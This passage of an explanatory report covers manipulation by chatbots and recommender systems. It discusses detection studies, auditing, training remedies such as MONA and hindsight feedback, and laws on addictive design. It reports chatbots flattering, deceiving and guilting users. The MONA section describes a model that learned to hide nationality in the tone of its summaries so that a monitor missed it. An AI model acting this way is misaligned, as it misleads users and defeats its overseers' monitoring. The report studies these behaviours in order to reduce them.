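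Participants without DISARM seem to have suspected little. They rated their trust in the chatbot's intentions at 5.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.5 among those who had seen the warnings. But even people who saw the warnings challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6 per cent of their messages. They disputed the content of the advice in 28 per cent and offered no resistance in about 40 per cent.

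In DISARM, however, the chatbot chose its tactic before writing each reply and the interface displayed that choice, so the system did not have to detect anything. Two of the researchers also tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's labels barely matched theirs, scoring 0.01 to 0.11. A product that used such a model to warn people about other companies' chatbots would be close to guessing.

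The experiment also had no honest chatbot for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the warnings would put people off good advice. This matters because most warnings would be false alarms if the detector were like the one in the example above. Trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups by the end of the study, after the researchers revealed the chatbot's hidden goal.

### What outside auditors can see

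Outsiders can look for manipulation by opening test accounts, asking users to donate their data or seeking access to a company's records. Researchers using a test account control what information the system receives about its user. De Freitas and colleagues used this method when they had a language model send goodbye messages to companion apps. A researcher could look for targeting by opening pairs of accounts that differ in one respect, such as a mention of gambling debts, and comparing the replies.

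Test accounts can't show how the replies affect people, since there is no real user. A new account also lacks the months of history that a system may respond to, and the researcher has to guess which users the system treats differently. If it singles out 2 per cent of users on grounds that nobody outside the company knows, a set of 50 realistic accounts would have only a 64 per cent chance of including at least one such account. A 95 per cent chance would take about 150 accounts.

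Donated data come from real people with their own histories, and researchers can combine them with surveys, as they did with the 237 Character.AI users who shared their chats. But the volunteers may be unusual. People who hide a relationship with a chatbot from their spouse, or who think a chatbot has helped them uncover a conspiracy, are probably less likely to share their transcripts. Studying rare problems also requires many conversations. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, researchers would need about 3,900 conversations from different people to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case. To estimate the rate to within a fifth either way, they would need about 125,000, even if they classified every conversation correctly.

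A large company's records contain enough conversations to measure how common manipulation is. They can also include the results of past experiments and the company's reasons for choosing one version over another, which neither test accounts nor donated chats would reveal. Some laws require platforms to share data with researchers, but logs of clicks and messages rarely show how users' lives turned out. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and rating scales so that others can run the same analysis on other chatbots. If several companies ran it and released the results, outsiders could at least compare them.

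### Harm to a few people, or over many months

Companies often compare versions of a product by their average results, which can hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises wellbeing by half a point out of 100 for 98 per cent of users and lowers it by 20 points for the other 2 per cent. The average change is

0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 20 = +0.09,

so the new version looks slightly better than the old one. To find the harm, the company would have to identify the people most likely to be vulnerable before the test, give a random half of them the new version, and compare the two halves. If it had identified the right people, the difference would be 20 points.

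The company has to choose this group in advance because the chatbot may affect who would belong to it later. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the heaviest users in the month-long study by OpenAI and MIT had the worst outcomes, but if the company picked out such users afterwards, it would be unclear whether heavy use had led to the bad outcomes or the reverse.

Harm that builds up slowly is hard to detect because each conversation can look harmless. A chatbot could make someone slightly more likely each week to consult it instead of a friend without writing anything a reviewer would flag. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time. OpenAI calls recognising such risks "a difficult, long-term challenge", and its work on the problem has focused on self-harm and harm to others.

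Short experiments can miss slow harm too. Suppose a new version of a chatbot increases users' reliance on it by 0.2 points a week on a 100-point scale, and users' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. After two weeks the difference is 0.4 points, and the company would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. After 50 weeks the difference is 10 points, and 63 people in each group would be enough.

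A company could run such a test by withholding a feature, such as memory, from a small random group of users for a year, then surveying both groups, including people who had left. Tracking users over time without a comparison group is not enough to show what caused a change. Sharma and colleagues found that, among the conversations that users rated, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell why. The increase might have come from new models, a change in who was giving feedback, or people becoming more willing to confide in a chatbot. If Anthropic had kept a random group of users on an older model throughout, comparing them with everyone else would have shown how much the new models contributed.

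## Training and design changes meant to reduce manipulation

When manipulation is rare, most alerts about it would be false, so researchers have also tried to remove the incentive for it. Filtering the training data did not achieve this in the therapy experiment, and "Sponsored" labels had little measurable effect on which books people chose. More ambitious remedies change what a system is rewarded for, or when users give the feedback it learns from. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from simulations, and each remedy leaves some kind of influence unaddressed.

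### Predicting a shift and penalising it

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a company estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. The method uses records of what people were offered and what they chose to train a neural network that estimates a person's current preferences from their history. A fixed formula uses those preferences to predict the person's next choice, and training adjusts the network when the prediction is wrong. The company can then try out the new recommender on this model of the user. The recommender offers some items, the model simulates the user's choice, that choice is added to the history, and the network estimates the preferences again.

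A forecast of this kind doesn't show which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining a bad change. They name some "safe shifts" that they trust, then measure how far the forecast departs from them:

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ ].

Here xₜ is the item the person chooses at step t, uₜ represents their preferences after using the recommender, and sₜ represents the preferences they would have had at that step under a safe shift. All three are lists of numbers, and x · u is the item's value to someone with preferences u. E is the average over all possible outcomes. Suppose a man's feed now consists of political videos that he values at 0.9 each but would have valued at 0.4 after a safe shift. Each video then adds 0.5 to the distance.

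The simplest safe shift is no change at all, but because people's tastes change anyway, Carroll and colleagues add a "natural" shift, the one a person would undergo with a recommender that picks items at random. Using random recommendations to stand in for having no recommender is debatable, because a random selection of what people upload also influences them. The penalised recommender maximises the summed value of the items a person chooses, judged by her current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations.

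The test used simulated users who chose more predictably if they held certain tastes, so a recommender could gain by moving them towards those tastes.

| Recommender | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
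| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

On the sums in the last column, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 35 per cent worse than the short-horizon recommender, which scored 40 per cent worse than penalised reinforcement learning. The penalised recommender was bound to do well on this measure because it maximised that sum. Ordinary reinforcement learning did best on engagement alone, and adding the penalty reduced engagement by 30 per cent.

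More usefully, the method still worked when the recommender trained only on the learned model of users. The penalised recommender scored 15.52 with the simulated users themselves, against 3.36 without the penalty. But the learned model's estimate for the unpenalised recommender was 7.17, about twice its true score. A company relying on such a model might rank its recommenders correctly but still underestimate how much the worst one changes people.

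Carroll and colleagues also had to assume a formula for how preferences lead to choices, and nobody knows the correct formula for real users. The penalty applies to every change in preferences outside the safe list, so a feed would be penalised even for introducing someone to chamber music.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea by limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline. When preferences can't be observed, it suggests comparing what people would choose in a fixed situation. It acknowledges that the right baseline depends on culture and stage of life. For example, a fourteen-year-old's tastes change quickly even without an app's influence, so a limit suited to an adult would flag almost all of those changes.

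### Giving no credit for changing the user

A designer can also leave preferences free to change but stop the system from gaining by changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. Their objective scores each action a as

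score(a) = expected reward from a, with the delicate part as it would be after a default action.

A feed could make the woman who reads a little of everything keen on immigration stories and so triple her clicks. This objective scores the feed's future immigration stories at the one-in-ten rate at which she would have clicked on them without that influence, so making her keener doesn't raise the feed's score.

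A toy example in the paper shows how this differs from a penalty. Someone is standing on the short path to an ice cream. Pushing them into the river and taking the short path earns 10 points, while the long way round earns 1. An ordinary learner pushes the person, but a learner with the path-specific objective goes the long way because it calculates the value of the short path as if the person were still standing there. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, a feed built this way could serve an interest that a user had picked up elsewhere, rather than locking her into her original tastes.

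Farquhar and colleagues tried the objective in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. It slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Some drift remained because the simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Accurate recommendations changed them faster because those recommendations repeated the same topics.

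The method is therefore safe only where influence that the system has no incentive to exert is mostly harmless. The researchers call this property stability and say that it seems hard to prove. They suggest that political preferences may be stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides, though a teenager's feelings about her body may not be. The calculation also requires knowing what a user's interests would have been if the system had acted differently, which no experiment can reveal beyond a single step without further assumptions.

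### Approval in place of a long horizon

Both of these methods need a model of how people change. A short horizon needs none, but it permits clickbait and makes a system less capable. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to restore the lost foresight with a human or automated overseer. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the system maximises only

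r = r(immediate) + r(approval),

where the approval term is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later on. The overseer has to make that estimate without seeing the results.

Training with a long horizon could teach a chatbot to make someone dependent on it over, say, thirty conversations, because the person's later visits would add to the reward for the early conversations that led to them. MONA rewards an early conversation only according to the overseer's judgement of it at the time, so a slow scheme is rewarded only if the overseer can see where it is going and approves.

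None of the paper's three tests involved influence on users, but one showed how long-horizon training can teach a model to evade a monitor. A language model first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, for example describing identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without knowing nationality.

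MONA's protection depends on keeping results out of the approval. When the researchers based approval on how a frozen copy of the model decided the loan, the hidden signals came back. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces another of the tests, describes the same problem as a spectrum, with MONA coming closer to ordinary reinforcement learning the more approval depends on results. A company that approved replies because similar ones had brought users back would be partway to ordinary reinforcement learning.

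MONA can't prevent manipulation that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where a flattering answer gets a thumbs up immediately. A system trained with MONA also still has an incentive to mislead its overseer about the current step. The researchers designed MONA for much more capable future systems, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 because it may reduce performance.

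### Asking people once they know what happened

Flattery succeeds partly because people rate advice before acting on it. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, argues that ratings from a single session favour immediate comfort over what helps a person later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested collecting ratings after simulated consequences, which avoids waiting for real ones. A chatbot advises a simulated shopper, the shopper decides, and a language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the shopper needed. The shopper then rates the advice.

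When Liang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on immediate ratings, it learned to tell shoppers that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. Training on ratings given after the simulated outcome taught it to say that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who found out whether a product met their needs only after choosing it.

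| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The usefulness score is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Before they knew the outcome, people were about equally pleased with both chatbots. A company that compared the two by end-of-chat ratings would therefore have no reason to prefer the honest one.

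Shopping for a television suits this method because the outcome is quick and clear. For the man with the restaurant plan, the simulation would have to predict whether the restaurant survives. Liang and colleagues argue that the prediction needn't be accurate, as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told him, because raising his hopes then earns the chatbot no extra reward. That seems right, but a simulation in which most restaurants thrive would still reward encouragement. On a public sycophancy benchmark where lower is better, hindsight training only lowered the model's score from 0.685 to 0.667.

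The MONA paper objects to hindsight feedback in principle, because rewarding results encourages schemes that take many steps. The objection is strongest for agents that carry out long tasks. A chatbot that answers two questions about a television has little opportunity for such a scheme, and its most likely fault is a single misleading reply, which MONA can't prevent. Real hindsight feedback, collected months later, may also be unreliable because the system may have changed the person giving the rating by then.

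### Other signals for feeds

Social media companies already rank posts by more than clicks. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and adds evidence from public statements and leaked documents.

One such signal is a survey about a particular post, such as whether it was worth the user's time. Five of the seven platforms used these surveys, although a commentary by the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls their use in recommendation "far from pervasive". Few users see a survey, so a model has to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, meaning the predictions explained about 4 per cent of the variation. Even so, when Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political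 posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

Asking people in advance what they will like may be more informative. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), users of the film site MovieLens guessed how they would rate particular films, and their guesses predicted the later ratings better than all the site's own signals combined. But users did not answer most requests for a guess.

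People use controls such as "see less like this" even less. On most platforms, at most a few per cent of users touch any control other than the follow button. The rare complaints are still valuable. When Facebook used them to predict which posts people would dislike, the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 per cent, and people reported that slightly more posts were worth their time.

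The loss of engagement from these changes varies widely. The table combines figures from Cunningham and colleagues with results from *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). For six months around the 2024 US election, Stray, Baker and colleagues used a browser extension to give 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, which promoted things like news from varied sources or posts that both parties would find worthwhile.

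| Change | Effect on use |
|---|---|
| Mostly chronological feed, 2020 | Time spent fell 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months |
| YouTube ranks sensational videos lower | Watch time fell 0.5% after three weeks, but was up after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality scores from its ranking | Impressions rose about 0.4% after a month, but activity was lower after two years |
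| Stray and colleagues' alternative feeds | −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, −0.20 on Reddit, +0.32 on X |

Abandoning prediction altogether is expensive for companies, while adjusting it seems to cost them little and may eventually be profitable. But companies usually decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks. On the basis of such a test, YouTube would have dropped its change, and Facebook would have kept the version that eventually reduced activity. Some of the apparent conflict between profit and users' interests may therefore come from short tests.

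The downsides of ranking a feed entirely by what people say they want are unknown. Milli and colleagues built such a feed from posts that their 806 participants had already rated, so nobody scrolled through the feed itself.

Small adjustments can also have unintended effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studied a campaign on a video platform that changed at most one in 400 of each user's recommendations. Total use rose by about 2 per cent in the week of the campaign and night-time use by nearly 15 per cent, apparently because the recommender adapted to how people reacted. A company that changes its feed for users' benefit would need to check how the recommender adapts to the change.

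### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they optimise for

In August 2025, a few months after it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that it did not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks, and that it cared more about whether people did what they came to do. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and said that ChatGPT should help people think through a personal decision such as a breakup without deciding for them. When it announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it repeated that it does not optimise for time spent.

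The August statement added that OpenAI does pay attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. It often does, but the version called HH had also done very well on daily return before its flattery became a scandal. A companion that makes people feel guilty for leaving could score well too, even if its sessions got no longer. Giving up time spent as a goal therefore removes only part of the incentive to manipulate users.

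Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses the model's conduct more than the company's measures. It tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship does them good. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if they have said they do, Claude should give a different kind of help. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping them find support elsewhere.

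The constitution also contains a test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. A similar test for a betting company's offer is whether it would still work if the company explained its timing. The constitution's test would count against the chatbots that steered shoppers towards sponsored books, including Claude Opus 4.5, which was released before Anthropic published the constitution. Repeating the sponsored-book experiment on later models would be a fair test of whether the constitution has changed anything.

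Outsiders can check some of these promises by testing replies, as researchers did with companion apps' responses to goodbyes, but most published results come from the companies themselves. OpenAI, for example, used its own standard and set of conversations when it reported that its updated GPT-5 handled emotional reliance much better. Anthropic's reward model did no better than chance at avoiding disempowering replies, so a written principle may have little effect unless training enforces it.

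Only the companies can check what their training rewards. Outsiders cannot see how much weight OpenAI now gives a thumbs up relative to other signals, or whether it would still favour a version that brought more people back each day when deciding what to launch. They also cannot see how Anthropic scores Claude's replies against the constitution.

### Overriding what people choose

All of these remedies give less weight to what users click on or approve of, which raises the question of who decides what users should get. Stray and colleagues' feeds reduced people's hostility to the other party by about 1.5 points out of 100, but also made their reported experience of social media worse by 0.038 standard deviations on average. The experience worsened more in the feeds that inserted news or posts that challenge political stereotypes. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that these feeds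 may have displaced posts that people valued. Reducing hostility may be worth a slightly worse experience, but a user who never asked for that trade-off could reasonably disagree.

Surveys don't remove the problem, because whoever writes the question influences the answer. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. The company could then say it was following its users' wishes.

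Defaults have a similar effect. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72 per cent of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure is good evidence of what people want. But most people turned the counts back on when they were hidden by default, which suggests that an easily reversed default overrides users' choices much less than a ranking they can't see.

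The remedies also differ in how much they depend on designers' judgments about what is good for users. A path-specific objective only removes the feed's reward for changing someone's interests, so designers don't have to decide which interests are good. They do have to make such a judgment when they add news to a feed or promote posts that bridge political divides. Ranking by engagement isn't neutral either, because designers decide how much each action counts, for example by weighting a reply ten times as heavily as a like.

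Designers have the strongest case for intervening when users themselves want the change. People in the digital addiction experiment chose to limit their future screen time, so enforcing those limits in a feed would respect their wishes. The case is weaker for a lonely man who has thought about it and wants a warm AI companion every evening. A designer who makes the companion colder to protect him may well be wrong about what is good for him, and in the month-long trial with British adults, colder chatbots had no detectable benefit for people's health.

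## Laws, regulators and lawsuits

Regulators and courts can force companies to hand over records that outside researchers never see, but laws differ widely in what has to be proved. A violation of the European Union's AI Act requires both a manipulative technique and significant harm. The EU's separate rules for large platforms require only that a company handled a risk badly. A person who sues in the United States usually has to show that the product injured them. Most of the important cases were still unfinished in December 2026.

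### Hidden or exploitative techniques

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets them. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes these guidelines as non-binding.

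Two of the bans concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", in the wording that Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The guidelines split each ban into conditions, and according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a regulator must establish all of them. For Article 5(1)(a) they come to roughly this:

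1. The system uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
3. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion app might answer every goodbye by promising to tell the user one more thing. The manipulative technique would probably be the easiest part of a case to prove, since the promise worked less well on people who saw through it. The company might reply that it never planned this behaviour and that the chatbot picked it up in training. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's ban on manipulation applies even without an intention to manipulate, although that fits awkwardly with the word "purposefully" in the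 ban.

Distortion is harder to prove. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that the promise changes behaviour, since the promise kept people 82 seconds longer. But a user who stays to hear the news knows she is staying, so the regulator would have to argue that the app misled her about whether there was any news.

The case would most likely fail for lack of significant harm. If the trick worked every night for a year, she would lose a little over eight hours, which is annoying but hardly significant. A regulator would need evidence of something worse, such as lost sleep or dependence, but the month-long trials of chatbots found little average effect on health. The regulator would not have to wait until someone was harmed, though, because likely harm is enough.

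Article 5(1)(b) would help if the user were thirteen, because age is a listed vulnerability and the technique would not need to be hidden. It is less clear whether the article protects a lonely man of forty, because the Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of a vulnerable situation, but not loneliness. Significant harm is a condition here too.

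Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that, under the guidelines, the AI Act also does not apply to development before a system goes on the market. Without such an exemption, the researchers who trained a chatbot to exploit simulated gamblers might have had a legal problem. But the exemption also means that a company does not breach Article 5 merely by rewarding a chatbot for keeping people talking, and the regulator has to show what the released product does to people.

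### Addictive design and the case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires much less proof. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the systemic risks of their services under Article 34 and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks under Article 35 (Isola, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026). TikTok has 170 million users in the EU (Verfassungsblog, *Just One More Video…*, 2026). Most companion apps probably have too few users for these duties to apply.

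The Commission issued several sets of preliminary findings on design in 2026.

| Date | Company | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations |
| July | TikTok | Protection of minors |
| July | Meta | Addictive design on Facebook and Instagram |
| November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed |

All of these findings are provisional, and the companies can inspect the evidence and contest it. A confirmed breach can bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of global turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be around $11 billion. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram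 dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) covers the findings against Meta.

In February 2026 the European Commission argued that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also found that users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that parental controls required time and skill from parents. The Commission did not have to identify any addicted person to reach these preliminary findings. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the changes it wants, which include phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks and changing the recommender.

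The November findings concern the engagement incentive itself. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials believed this was the first enforcement action anywhere to directly challenge a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because their case is that individually harmless videos, such as those about what somebody eats in a day, may be harmful when users see hundreds in a row. They also found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

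The Commission wants TikTok to recommend videos based on what users explicitly ask for rather than on signals such as viewing time. That would remove some of the reward for holding people's attention. It may be difficult to do well, since few users answer surveys or use their feed controls.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a wider law on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the member states' Council have yet to take positions on it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply a year after the law enters into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for some cross-border breaches.

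Article 10 would prohibit traders from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. An annex lists ten dark patterns (designs that steer people into things they did not intend) that would always be illegal. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

Article 17 covers addictive features, including autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*, services would have to let users turn off features that they designed to encourage compulsive use, or that they could reasonably foresee would encourage it. Services would also have to disclose the odds of paid loot boxes and let adults disable them, and under-18s could not buy them. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword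 to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a September bill on children's online safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

A companion app that tries to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye would face more legal risk under the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act than under the AI Act. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the same legal category as a purchase. A regulator would therefore not need to prove significant harm to object to a trick that prolongs a chat by a few minutes. An app that kept sending pleas to stay after the user said goodbye might also fall under the ban on repeated attempts to reverse a decision, depending on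 how regulators interpret the ban.

A person's circumstances, as well as age or disability, could make them vulnerable, but only if the circumstances were "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent bereavement might qualify, but ordinary loneliness might not. This test still gives more weight to a customer's state of mind than the English Court of Appeal did in RTM's gambling case, where it held that vulnerability was irrelevant to consent.

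### The Los Angeles verdict

In the United States, individuals have sued technology companies over addictive design. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The award was $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. The jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being.

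In June 2026, the judge rejected attempts by Meta and YouTube to overturn the verdict. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026) also describes YouTube's challenge. An appeal court could still set the verdict aside.

Six million dollars is a trivial sum for either company, but a thousand such awards would total $6 billion. The verdict is weaker evidence about users in general, because jurors had to decide what happened to one woman. They could be right about her even if the same feed doesn't harm most users.

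TikTok recently settled a case with the state of Alabama. Commission officials told journalists that the settlement covered the recommender in less depth than their own case.

### Rules for companion chatbots

California, New York and China have written rules specifically for chatbots that behave like companions. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the table uses that draft.

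| | California, SB 243 | New York | China, December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder that the companion is AI | If a reasonable person might think it human, and for known minors | At the start of a conversation, at most once a day, and every three hours in a long one | Prominent notice, with further reminders if the user seems over-reliant |
| Breaks | Every three hours for known minors | None | Reminder after two hours of continuous use |
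| Minors | Limits on sexual content | No separate rules | Special mode, and a guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
| Suicide and self-harm | Published protocol with referral to crisis services | Protocol with referral to crisis services | A person must take over the conversation |
| Dependence | No direct duty | No direct duty | Companies must not aim to create it, and must assess it and intervene |
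| Leaving | No rule | No rule | Companies must not obstruct a user who wants to leave |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Government regulators |

An app could answer a user's goodbye every night with pleas to stay and still comply with the duties in the California and New York columns. An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their apps from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging greater use. The legislature removed that requirement, and the remaining provisions mostly concern disclosure and emergencies.

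Reminders that a companion is software are of limited use because most users already know it, as did the woman whose companion threatened to kill himself. Labels also had little measurable effect in the bookshop experiment. A reminder to take a break at least interrupts the session, but someone who talks for twenty minutes every night will never see one.

The Chinese draft directly addresses both dependence and the obstruction of users who try to leave. A company can assess dependence only by monitoring private conversations for signs of it, and because serious cases are rare, many of the users it flagged would not be dependent. The rule against obstructing an exit avoids both problems. A regulator can check compliance by saying goodbye to the app a few hundred times, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

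### Unfair and deceptive practices

Older consumer laws can also apply to chatbots. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove intent in either case.

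A company facing an unfairness claim over its chatbot's clingy replies to goodbyes would argue that users can avoid any injury by closing the window. Deception may be easier to prove, because the FTC can compare a company's public promises with its internal records. For example, the FTC would have a strong basis for a case if OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers proved false.

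The FTC has so far mostly sought information from AI companies. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed it subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that the FTC has found a violation.

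Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. More than a dozen private suits over alleged harms are also under way.

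The states' approach avoids some of the difficulty of proving manipulation. If a company advertised a product as safe while knowing of serious dangers, a court does not have to decide whether the chatbot's flattery bypassed anyone's judgement. A state could also win without proving anything about how the company trained the model.

### Where proof is hardest

The laws differ in whether a case needs intent or an identifiable victim.

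| Legal route | Intent | Harm to a particular person | Link to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Not needed if the effect is clear | Not needed if significant harm is likely | From technique to decision to harm |
| Digital Services Act | Not needed | Not needed | From design to a risk the company neglected |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | Foreseeability is enough | Not needed | From feature to compulsive use |
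| US personal injury suit | Carelessness is usually enough | Needed | From product to the claimant's injury |
| FTC unfairness case | Not needed | Substantial injury to consumers | From practice to injury |

Intent is therefore less of an obstacle than the philosophical debate might suggest. Evidence of what a company knew can still persuade a jury and may increase the damages.

Causation is probably the hardest thing for an individual to prove. Suppose a feature raises the rate of depression among heavy users from 10 in 100 to 15 in 100. Five of the 15 depressed users would have been well without it, but nobody can tell which five. If the feature multiplies the risk by R, the share of cases it caused is

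(R − 1) / R.

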